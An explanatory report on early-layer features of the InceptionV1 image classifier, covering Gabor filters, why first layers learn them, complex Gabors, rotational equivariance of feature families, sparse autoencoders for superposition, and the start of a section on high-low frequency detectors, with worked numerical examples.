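# Gabor filters, frequency detectors and rotational symmetry in the features of vision networks

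## What are features, filters and symmetries in an image network?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. For most of the 2010s, the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of small filters. Training sets the numbers in these filters. The first few layers are simple enough to study piece by piece. Their features, the properties of the input that they represent, include striped edges, short curves, and changes from fine to coarse texture.

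Many of these features come in families whose members differ only in orientation, size or colour. We can describe such a family by giving one member, the template, and listing the transformations that produce the others. To discuss how much of a network we can describe this way, and where the description fails, we need some vocabulary from signal processing, the study of trained networks, and group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

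### Convolution, neurons and layers

A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take this filter:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

and an image in which every row reads 0 0 0 1 1 1, dark on the left and bright on the right. Where the filter lies entirely on the dark part, the sum is 0. Where it lies entirely on the bright part, the negative and positive weights cancel and the sum is again 0. At the two positions where it straddles the boundary, the sum is 3. Sliding the filter along the row therefore gives 0 3 3 0, a map of where the vertical edge is. This sliding operation is convolution. (Mathematicians call it correlation, and keep "convolution" for a version that flips the filter first. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional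 Networks*, follow the habit of the field and use one word for both.)

If the bright side is on the left instead, the same filter gives −3. After each convolution, the network adds a constant, called the bias, and then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. With a bias of zero, the filter's output after the ReLU is positive for a dark-to-bright edge and zero for a bright-to-dark one. The output is also zero for a horizontal edge, because each row of the filter sums to zero.

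A layer contains many filters, and each produces its own map, or channel. From the second layer on, a filter takes the previous layer's maps as input, so it has one weight for every incoming channel at every position in its window. In this report, "neuron" means a whole channel, because a filter applies the same weights at every position in the image.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, described the network in which researchers have studied most of these features. The authors called it GoogLeNet; the later literature mostly calls it InceptionV1. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, has 22 layers with weights, and sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Its first five layers are these:

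| Layer | Filter window | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches | 28×28 | 480 |

These layers have 1,056 neurons in total. A filter in conv2d0 covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights, and one can view them directly as a small picture. Most of these filters are Gabor filters (striped patches that fade out towards the edges) or colour-contrast detectors. The 1×1 filters in conv2d1 only mix channels at a single position. The grid shrinks between layers partly because of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the two "mixed" layers, the network runs several branches in parallel and joins their outputs. The branches of mixed3b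 have 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, and the 96 in the 5×5 branch include most of the well-studied curve detectors.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

After the first layer, the weights no longer apply directly to pixels, so a picture of them explains little by itself. Researchers have to work out what makes a neuron fire by observing how it responds to different images.

Feature visualization constructs an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Because the network is differentiable, it is possible to compute how a small change in each pixel would change the neuron's activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, for 2,560 steps. Each adjustment is made to increase the activation, which makes the method useful for separating what causes the neuron to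 fire from what merely accompanies those causes. Without further constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but resembles no photograph. Olah and colleagues suppress this noise by slightly shifting, scaling and rotating the image at every step, and by adding other constraints, so some of what appears in the image reflects those choices.

The method also tends to show only one of the things a neuron responds to. One neuron in the later layer mixed4a produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, apparently the top of a dog's head. In a set of images generated to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to fur texture, although one showed a spoon.

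A more serious doubt is whether InceptionV1 processes a visualization in the same way as a natural image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with visualizations for the units of the last layer, one per category. It compared the activity they caused in each earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the match was about as poor as between photographs of two unrelated categories. This result does not carry over directly to early vision, because the test concerns last-layer units and a visualization for a neuron in conv2d1 has only two convolutions to pass through. Still, the paper's advice to use visualizations to form a hypothesis and then test it by other means seems right for early layers too.

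Another way to study a neuron is to run the network over a large collection of photographs and see which ones activate it. These dataset examples show what the neuron does on realistic input, including any second, unrelated kind of image that activates it. Visualization is better at isolating what causes the activation. If a neuron responds to a certain blue, its best examples may all be aeroplanes, and you can't tell from the photographs alone whether it is responding to the sky or the wings. Looking at only the strongest examples can also mislead, because a neuron can respond to one thing at full strength and to a mix of others at half strength. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore draws examples at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation observed.

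Tuning curves come from neuroscience. To make one, an experimenter draws synthetic images that vary in one property and plots the response against that property. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tests units of AlexNet, an earlier classifier, with 362 shapes from past experiments on neurons in the brain.

For early vision the two properties that matter most are orientation and spatial frequency. Both are easiest to define on a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness at the point (x, y) is

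cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)).

Here f is the spatial frequency, in light-dark cycles per pixel, and θ is the orientation, measured as the direction across the stripes. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. Fine texture has a high frequency, and a smooth sky has a low one. A grating looks the same after half a turn, so its orientation ranges only from 0 to 180 degrees. The orientation of an edge with a dark side and a bright side covers the full 360 degrees, because half a turn swaps the two sides.

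One can work out the tuning curves of the 3×3 filter above by hand. For vertical stripes of frequency f, up to half a cycle per pixel, the filter's largest response over all stripe positions is 6 sin(2πf). This is 6 for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels and about 0.9 for stripes that repeat every 40. It is zero when light and dark alternate at every pixel, because the left and right columns of the filter then cover equal brightness. On a patch that brightens by one unit per pixel in the direction θ, the response is 6 cos θ, which the ReLU cuts off at zero. This orientation curve peaks at 0 degrees, falls to half its peak at 60 and reaches zero at 90.

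These curves suggest that the filter detects vertical edges at a medium frequency, but it also gives 3 for a single bright line under its right-hand column, which no sweep of ramps would have revealed. In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022), who studied neurons in the brain, describe a tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. The curve can be precise along that slice and uninformative everywhere else. The three methods are worth combining because they fail in different places.

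### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Sometimes all the methods agree that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened a series of neuron studies of InceptionV1, calls such neurons polysemantic. It discusses one in the layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualizations show whiskers and shiny bonnets separately, so the neuron is not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

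The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning features to overlapping combinations of neurons. Cars provide a suggestive example. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects little besides cars, based on wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

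A toy case shows how superposition can work without confusion. Four neurons can carry six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons, since four neurons form six pairs. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). A later neuron can read out any feature by adding the activations of its pair, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. This gives 1 for the pair 1 and 2, and 0 for the other five pairs. Each neuron takes part in three features, so anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would call them all polysemantic. The scheme fails when two features appear together. For example, if the pairs 1, 2 and 3, 4 are both active, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) and all six features seem to be present. Superposition therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together, which is mostly true of cars and dogs.

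If features are combinations of neurons, one would like to recover the combinations. A list of activations is a vector x with one entry per neuron, and a combination of neurons is a direction in the same space. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small model that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

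where b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x), never negative, gives the strength of feature i. Training usually minimizes a loss with two terms:

‖x − b − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The reconstruction term penalizes whatever the sum fails to reproduce. The sparsity term penalizes the total strength of the features in use, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction term. In the toy case, the dictionary could describe (1, 1, 0, 0) as neuron 1 plus neuron 2, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or as the single direction (1, 1, 0, 0), whose length is √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct it perfectly, so the total penalty is lower for the single direction, which is the true feature.

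Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers of InceptionV1. The SAEs had twice as many directions as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. The earlier studies had failed to classify neuron 44 in conv2d1. The SAE split it into detectors of brightness gradients at various orientations, of colour contrast, and of edges regardless of which side is dark. This is encouraging, but Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without a systematic test.

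An SAE can find only what is in the activations it receives, and λ and the dictionary size limit the level of detail. For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton used a single branch of each layer, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose window suited it best. A later run on all of mixed3b found no feature entirely within the 5×5 branch; the most concentrated had about 80 percent of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which an SAE trained on one layer would capture only in part.

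### Groups, and what it means for a family to be equivariant

A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. Rotating by 180 degrees and then by 270 is the same as rotating by 90, and rotating by 270 undoes a rotation by 90. Shifts of an image by whole pixels form an infinite group.

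An action of a group specifies what its abstract transformations do to some kind of object. The notation g·x means the result of applying the transformation g to the object x. Applying h and then g must give the same result as applying their combination gh, and the transformation that does nothing must leave x unchanged. The same group can act on different kinds of objects. For example, a quarter turn can act on a picture by moving its pixels, or on a list of four numbers by moving each number one place along.

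The orbit of x is the set of everything the group produces from x, and the stabilizer of x is the set of transformations in the group that leave x unchanged. Under rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a patch with a dark left half and a bright right half has an orbit of four patches, and only the 0-degree rotation leaves it unchanged. A bright line through the centre is also unchanged by a half turn, so its stabilizer has two members, and its orbit consists of the vertical line and the horizontal one. All four rotations leave a plus sign unchanged, so its orbit contains only the plus sign. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabilizer equals the size of the group, which here gives 4×1, 2×2 and 1×4. Neurons differ in the same way, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*: curve detectors repeat only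 after a full 360 degrees, line detectors after 180, and detectors of hatched texture after 90.

Now let f be a function that takes an image and returns activations. It is invariant if transforming the image changes nothing, f(g·x) = f(x). It is equivariant if transforming the image changes the output in a matching way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

In the equation, g acts on images on the left side and on activations on the right. Cohen and Welling point out that invariance is the special case in which g leaves the activations unchanged. Convolution is the standard example of equivariance, because shifting the image shifts the activation map with it, apart from effects at the borders. A convolutional network therefore needs one vertical-edge neuron instead of thousands of copies at different positions.

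Convolution gives no such guarantee for rotation. Turn an image with a vertical edge by 90 degrees, and our filter goes from 3 to 0. A family can supply what the single filter lacks. Take the filter above, which responds when brightness rises to the right, and turn it anticlockwise in steps of 90 degrees to get detectors for brightness that rises upwards, to the left and downwards. On the original edge the four give 3, 0, −3 and 0; after the ReLU and division by 3, the response vector is

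(1, 0, 0, 0).

Turn the image a quarter turn anticlockwise, and the bright side is at the top. The vector becomes

(0, 1, 0, 0).

Another quarter turn gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and after four the activity is back where it began.

This works for any image because turning both the filter and the patch beneath it only reorders the nine products, so their sum stays the same. The response of the "up" detector to the turned image therefore equals the response of the "right" detector to the original, and the same holds for each neighbouring pair of detectors around the circle. The ReLU preserves this because it acts on each number separately, provided that all four detectors have the same bias. For example, before any rescaling, a patch that brightens at an angle of 30 degrees gives (5.2, 3, 0, 0), and the same patch after a quarter turn gives (0, 5.2, 3, 0).

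For a rotated family, equivariance means that rotation permutes the channels. No single detector has this property. Cohen and Welling likewise observe that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not. The example covered only one point, the centre of rotation. Over a whole image the positions also move, and recent work on rotation-equivariant networks, such as *GC-LIF* (2026), describes the action as a cyclic shift along the list of orientations and a rotation of each map. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) builds the cyclic shift into its layers, with filters rotated in steps of 90 degrees.

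Adding up the responses of an equivariant family is an easy way to get an invariant quantity. In the last example, the four responses sum to 8.2 both before and after the turn. But the sum doesn't show which way the edge faces, and a later layer needs that information to assemble a circle out of edges.

Four detectors handle only quarter turns. If the original ramp, whose response is (6, 0, 0, 0), is turned by 45 degrees, the response becomes (4.2, 4.2, 0, 0), which is not a reordering of the first. Smaller rotations require more detectors, and for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues use a group of ten rotations, 36 degrees apart. The design of InceptionV1 does not force its neurons into this pattern. They say that the equation holds "at least approximately" for the curve detectors, while some other families are missing some rotated copies.

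## What is a Gabor filter, and why do first layers learn them?

The Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer are a good first example of a template with transformations, because one formula with a few parameters describes all of these striped patches, and we can compare it with the trained weights.

### The formula

To build a Gabor filter, take a grating and multiply it by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the centre and falls smoothly towards zero. Let u = x cos θ + y sin θ be the distance from the centre across the stripes, and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ the distance along them. The weight at the point (x, y) is

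g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πu/λ + φ).

The exponential is the envelope and the cosine is the wave inside it. The orientation θ rotates the whole pattern. The wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, so the spatial frequency is 1/λ. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the envelope, which determines whether the centre lies on a bright stripe, a dark one or the boundary between two. The width σ sets how quickly the patch fades across the stripes, and the aspect ratio γ makes the patch 1/γ times as long as it is wide.

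With γ = 1 the envelope is circular. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives the formula in this form, for a network whose training directly adjusts each filter's centre, frequency, width and phase. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses a bank of 42 Gabor filters with an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four visible oscillations per patch, values taken from measurements in the visual cortex.

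Here is a 7×7 filter with θ = 0, λ = 4, φ = −90°, σ = 1.5 and γ = 0.5:

```
0.08  0  -0.49  0  0.49  0  -0.08
0.11  0  -0.64  0  0.64  0  -0.11
0.13  0  -0.76  0  0.76  0  -0.13
0.14  0  -0.80  0  0.80  0  -0.14
0.13  0  -0.76  0  0.76  0  -0.13
0.11  0  -0.64  0  0.64  0  -0.11
0.08  0  -0.49  0  0.49  0  -0.08
```

One pixel to the right of the centre, the wave is cos(90° − 90°) = 1 and the envelope is exp(−1/4.5) = 0.80, so the weight is 0.80. Three pixels to the right, the wave is −1 and the envelope is 0.14, so the weight is −0.14. The three middle columns are a tapered version of the hand-made edge filter −1, 0, 1 from the previous section. With a phase of 0, the middle row is 0, −0.41, 0, 1, 0, −0.41, 0, and the filter detects a bright line. A phase of 90° swaps the sides of the edge filter, and a phase of 180° makes the filter detect dark lines.

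The edge filter's frequency tuning is fairly broad. It responds most strongly to stripes of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and its response falls to half at about 0.125 and 0.375. This range spans 1.6 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency).

Adding two coordinates for the centre of the patch and a strength for each of the three colours brings the description of a first-layer filter to ten numbers, compared with 147 weights. If all 64 filters in conv2d0 were perfect Gabors, 640 numbers could replace 9,408 weights. But the formula gives red, green and blue the same stripes at different strengths, so it can't describe a filter with stripes in one colour and a blob in another. It also leaves out every irregularity, including any that matter to the network. To find out whether any do, we would have to replace the weights with the fitted values and measure how much the network's outputs change.

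Rotating and scaling a single template can't produce every Gabor filter. Rotating an edge filter gives edge filters at other orientations, and rescaling it gives larger or smaller ones, but no combination of the two turns it into a line filter. Accounting for phase requires a separate transformation or a second template, although Olah and colleagues mention a 2011 sparse-coding model that used only one Gabor.

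### Precision in position and frequency

Gabor filters are named after Dennis Gabor, who published a paper on signals in communication engineering in 1946. Engineers before him described a signal either moment by moment or as a sum of frequencies. According to the website Information Philosopher, Gabor proposed to do both at once, and found that describing a signal more precisely in time made its frequency less certain, and vice versa. For example, a short click has a precise time but no precise pitch.

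The same trade-off holds for filters in space. The filter above has a spread of σ = 1.5 pixels in position. Plotted against frequency, its response is again close to a Gaussian, centred on 1/λ, with a spread of 1/(2πσ), or 0.11 cycles per pixel. If we double σ, the frequency spread halves, and the product of the two stays at 1/(2π). Gabor measured the widths differently, so that the smallest possible product came to 1/2, and he treated a signal of that size as one unit of information. Waves in a Gaussian envelope reach the minimum. (Strictly, the minimum belongs to a complex-valued signal, whose two parts are a line-type and an edge-type Gabor of the same size.)

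Physiologists then noticed the same shape in the response profiles of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to contrast at one place and one orientation. In *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop found that Gabor's signals describe these profiles well along one dimension, the preferred direction of motion. In 1985 John Daugman extended the mathematics to two dimensions. He derived a lower limit on the joint uncertainty of orientation, frequency and position, showed that two-dimensional Gabor filters reach it, and presented evidence that the response profiles of simple cells have this form.

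Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) took more detailed measurements in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*. They measured how 36 simple cells in cats responded to drifting gratings, drawing frequency and orientation in random order from a 16 by 16 array. In a companion paper, Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded that the Gabor function describes most spatial aspects of simple cells reasonably accurately, with phases spread evenly. Later recordings in monkeys differed somewhat, with phases clustering around pure edges and pure lines.

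Jones and Palmer also inferred that evolution had arrived at an optimal strategy for sampling images in space and frequency. This inference goes well beyond what the fit shows, because a filter's joint precision doesn't depend on the images it receives. A system could have maximally precise filters that were useless for the images it has to process. Field (1987) made this objection in general terms in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, arguing that the efficiency of a code is defined only relative to the images it has to encode. He therefore compared codes by how they represent scenes with trees, rocks and bushes.

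### A sparse code for photographs

Natural images contain long stretches where little changes, interrupted by edges. A code could exploit this by having many available patterns and using only a few for any one image. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether this requirement would be enough to produce Gabor-like patterns. They rewrote an image patch I as a sum of learned patterns b₁, b₂, and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂, and so on, and minimized

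‖I − Σ aᵢbᵢ‖² + β Σ S(aᵢ/s),

where β and s are constants. This is close to the loss of the sparse autoencoder in the previous section. For S(x) they tried −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x|, and obtained similar results with all of them.

For strength vectors of the same length, the penalty is lower when the strengths are unequal. With S(x) = log(1 + x²) and s = 1, it is 0.69 for (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71). Learning therefore moves towards patterns that can each account for a common structure on their own.

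For example, suppose a row of 16 pixels is dark on its left half and bright on its right. A code made of single pixels needs a strength for each of the eight bright pixels. A code made of waves that span the row needs a constant plus waves with 1, 3, 5 and 7 cycles, aligned so that they reinforce each other at the boundary and cancel elsewhere. Preprocessing in this experiment weakened the low frequencies, so most of what remains of the step lies near the boundary, and a few local edge patterns can represent it.

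Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were striped, oriented and confined to part of the patch. They covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves on average and were 1.3 times as long as wide. Olshausen and Field give about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2 for simple cells, so the agreement is reasonable but not exact. The monkey recordings also show fewer stripes per cell than sparse coding predicts.

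The best evidence that the stripes come from the images is a control with artificial data. When Olshausen and Field built images from a few random pixels, the method learned single pixels. When they built images from a few gratings or a few Gabors, it learned gratings or Gabors respectively. So the penalty does not by itself produce stripes.

They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which patches vary most. It gave waves that filled the whole patch. It gave the same waves for images with scrambled phases, which keep the strength of every frequency but contain no edges. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it can't detect how waves of different frequencies line up to form an edge.

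### Do networks need a reason to be sparse?

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) points out that classifiers learn localized filters even without a sparsity penalty. The sparse-coding result is therefore not enough to explain the filters in InceptionV1.

One answer is that the penalty was never the essential part. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that sparse coding, several models of learning in the brain and independent component analysis (ICA), a method that separates a signal into independent sources, all come down to one update rule:

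Δw ∝ x · f(w·x).

In the learning rule that Brito and Gerstner studied, each image patch changes the filter in the direction of the patch, by an amount that depends on a nonlinear function f of the filter's output. They compared candidate filters under five choices of f, using photographs whitened so that all frequencies had equal strength. A localized, oriented filter scored higher under all five than a filter that filled the patch or a random pattern. When they let the rule learn its own filters with ten functions, seven produced localized, oriented filters. A linear function and a symmetric one did not, and reversing the sign of a successful function gave random patterns. Brito and Gerstner conclude that neither sparse activity nor a surplus of neurons is necessary, and that the input statistics largely determine the filter's shape.

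Their account depends on kurtosis, a statistic that measures how often a quantity takes extreme values. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian quantity. It is high for the output of a Gabor filter on photographs, because the output is near zero on most patches and large on the few that contain a suitable edge.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked the excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution, in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. It stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In AlexNet, the Gabor filters formed at the same time. ICA, which searches directly for the most non-Gaussian outputs, produced similar filters from ImageNet patches.

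The timing is suggestive, but classification could produce edge filters for other reasons and raise the kurtosis as a by-product. Ricci and colleagues call the emergence of these filters in deep networks a key question for theory. Their proofs concern a simpler problem, finding one non-Gaussian direction hidden in Gaussian noise. For this problem, the number of examples the standard ICA algorithm needs grows with the fourth power of the input size, but only with the square for an adjusted form of stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train networks. For an input the size of a 7×7 colour patch, which has 147 values, the fourth power is about 467 million and the square is about 21,600, ignoring constant factors. On real patches, the standard ICA algorithm did better than the fourth power suggests because photographs are so strongly non-Gaussian.

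Lufkin and colleagues offer an explanation that uses no measure of sparsity or independence. They trained a single ReLU neuron to distinguish two kinds of one-dimensional signal, one with longer-range correlations than the other. The neuron learned a localized filter when the individual signal values had clearly negative excess kurtosis, meaning they lay mostly near two extremes. It learned a wave across the whole input when the excess kurtosis was clearly positive. Their approximation to the early learning dynamics predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs.

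This does not contradict the high kurtosis of Gabor outputs, which is a property of the filter's output, not of individual pixels. But one of their cases does count against output kurtosis as a general cause. For a family of heavy-tailed signals, every filter's output had infinite kurtosis, and the neuron still learned a wave. The model also produces neither orientation selectivity (stripes at an angle) nor phase selectivity, so it accounts for the envelope of a Gabor filter but leaves most of the rest unexplained.

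Networks can learn plain waves even from real photographs. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, studied networks that learn without labels, by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of one image and different outputs to different images. Their network had one layer of 256 filters, followed by a nonlinearity, an average over all positions and a linear projection. They proved that, for simple alterations and images whose statistics are the same at every position, the best filters are sinusoids with no envelope. Trained networks learned such sinusoids on both ImageNet and artificial noise. Localized filters appeared when training used the stronger alterations of current practice, with crops of random size and shape and nonlinear colour changes. Their presumed explanation is that localized filters keep the output more stable under such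 changes.

The task can also affect the shape of the filters. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026), filters learn to predict how the view changes as a window slides over a still image. They become localized, but they have a centre and an opposing surround, like cells in the retina, instead of oriented stripes.

Image statistics are the best-supported part of the explanation. Edges in photographs make localized, oriented filters informative, and many learning rules find such filters. But training on the same photographs also yields filters that are full waves or round spots, so the training objective and the architecture must also affect which filters are learned. None of these theories derives the filters of a deep classifier from its training on labels.

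### What first layers contain

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (2020) reports Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors in the first layer of every vision model its authors had examined. Olah and colleagues report that a fully connected network, which has no convolution, learns Gabor filters repeatedly at different positions.

However, training on natural images does not guarantee Gabors, at least at the scale of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares first layers trained on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training and three other learning rules, with the first layer of an untrained network. In all five cases, the filters look like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented Gabors. A score for how strongly a filter concentrates on one frequency averaged 1.99 after ordinary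 training and 1.73 without any training, a small difference compared with the variation between filters.

A different formula fits the filters of ConvNeXt, a more recent architecture whose depthwise layers apply each spatial filter to a single channel. Earlier work had reduced the filters of all its layers to eight recurring shapes, which *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) models well with Gaussians and their derivatives. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one bright lobe and one dark lobe, with no further stripes. Scale-space theory provides a separate argument for such filters in a first layer, deriving them from general requirements on how a vision system should treat images at different scales.

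On a small grid, the choice between the two formulas makes little difference. Measured across its stripes, the 7×7 Gabor computed above has a correlation of 0.97 with the first derivative of a Gaussian 0.8 pixels wide. So a good Gabor fit to a small filter with few stripes shows that the filter is local, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies, but it is weak evidence for the Gabor formula in particular.

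InceptionV1's first layer fits any formula less neatly than the first layers of other models. Olah and colleagues call its features "messy". They suspect that the training signal reached the early layers poorly, because the network predates batch normalization, which rescales activations during training and makes deep networks easier to train. A later version of the network in the TF-Slim software library uses batch normalization, and the researchers find its first-layer weights cleaner. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the two versions may differ in other ways too.

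The colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Torralba and Weiss's work suggests why a network might separate colour from brightness. In natural images, the red, green and blue values of a pixel are strongly correlated, and removing the correlation leaves roughly a grey channel, a red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel. When Torralba and Weiss trained their small network on colour images, each filter responded to just one of these channels.

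The Gabor filters of InceptionV1 almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. Because the ReLU discards negative values, one filter passes on the positive outputs and its opposite passes on the negative ones, so together they preserve the full value. Without the second filter, the layer would miss every edge whose light and dark sides were reversed, and every line that fell on a dark stripe of the filter.

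### Complex Gabors

The next layer, conv2d1, uses these pairs differently. Some of its neurons, called complex Gabors, respond to edges of one orientation largely regardless of the edges' exact position or which side is dark. These neurons have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign. Each filter in conv2d0 contributes through a single weight, and the max pooling between the two layers also adds some tolerance to position.

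We can work out how well such a sum hides the position of a pattern. Show the network a grating with the filters' own orientation and wavelength, and let φ now stand for the phase of the grating relative to the first filter. Four Gabors with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees then respond, up to a common factor, with cos φ, sin φ, −cos φ and −sin φ. The ReLU removes the negative values. Of cos φ and −cos φ, only the positive one survives, and it equals |cos φ|. The same goes for the other two, so the sum is

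|cos φ| + |sin φ|.

It equals 1 when the grating lines up with one of the filters and rises to 1.41, the square root of 2, halfway between two of them.

| Phase of the grating | One filter | Opposite pair | Four filters | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair of filters with opposite phases responds equally whichever side is dark, but its response drops to zero when the pattern shifts by 90 degrees, which is a single pixel for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. With four filters, the response no longer drops to zero, and with eight evenly spaced phases, the largest response would be only 8 percent greater than the smallest.

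The last column shows the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985. It takes two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds them. Since cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the result does not depend on the phase. Neuroscientists use the model for complex cells, which respond to oriented edges much as simple cells do but are less sensitive to shifts in the edge's position. InceptionV1 has no squaring operation, so its complex Gabors can only approximate the model by adding rectified outputs.

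The approximation also needs filters that match. The 7×7 edge filter computed earlier reaches 10.7 on its preferred grating and the corresponding line filter reaches 10.4, which is close enough. In a messy first layer, the available phases and strengths will be less even. A larger limitation is that photographs contain isolated edges more often than gratings, and the filters tolerate shifts in an edge's position only as far as the envelope extends. For a vertical edge half a pixel from the centre, we take the sum of our four filters' rectified outputs as 100 percent. The sum falls to 55 percent when the edge is 1.5 pixels from the centre and 19 percent at 2.5 pixels. These percentages stay the same if the dark and bright sides are swapped.

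Complex Gabors also remove the difficulty with phase. Among the simple filters, an edge detector and a line detector are separate templates, and rotating one never produces the other. A complex Gabor sums over phases and so responds to both edges and lines. Complex Gabors therefore differ from one another mainly in orientation and frequency, and like line detectors, they have only 180 degrees of distinct orientations. The next layer, conv2d2, joins the segments they detect into longer lines, corners and very small curves.

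## What does a high-low frequency detector respond to, and how is it built?

Gabor filters respond to changes in brightness, and so do the line and corner detectors that conv2d2 builds from them. The next layer, mixed3a, has fifteen neurons that respond to a change in texture, with fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred detail on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) explains what these neurons compute and how the network builds them.

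The researchers had not expected such a feature. Curve detectors were less surprising, because physiologists had already found them in animals and their use in vision is easy to guess. If the methods for studying neurons worked only on features that people can already name, they would give a skewed picture of the network. The fifteen neurons are a good test of those methods because nobody had a description of them ready.

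### Evidence from images

Feature visualizations of these neurons show a dense pattern on one side of the image and a smooth one on the other. To check whether the neurons also respond to something else, Schubert and colleagues added a diversity term, which favors sets of images that differ from one another. If a neuron had a second, unrelated trigger, it should then appear in at least one image. For neuron 136, the images varied, but all kept the contrast between fine and coarse. Other patterns formed along the dividing line, probably outside the area that strongly affects the neuron.

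The fine side of the visualizations contains only greens and magentas, probably because some of the neurons that supply the fine-texture signal also respond weakly to bright green and magenta. So the name "high frequency" slightly simplifies what this side detects.

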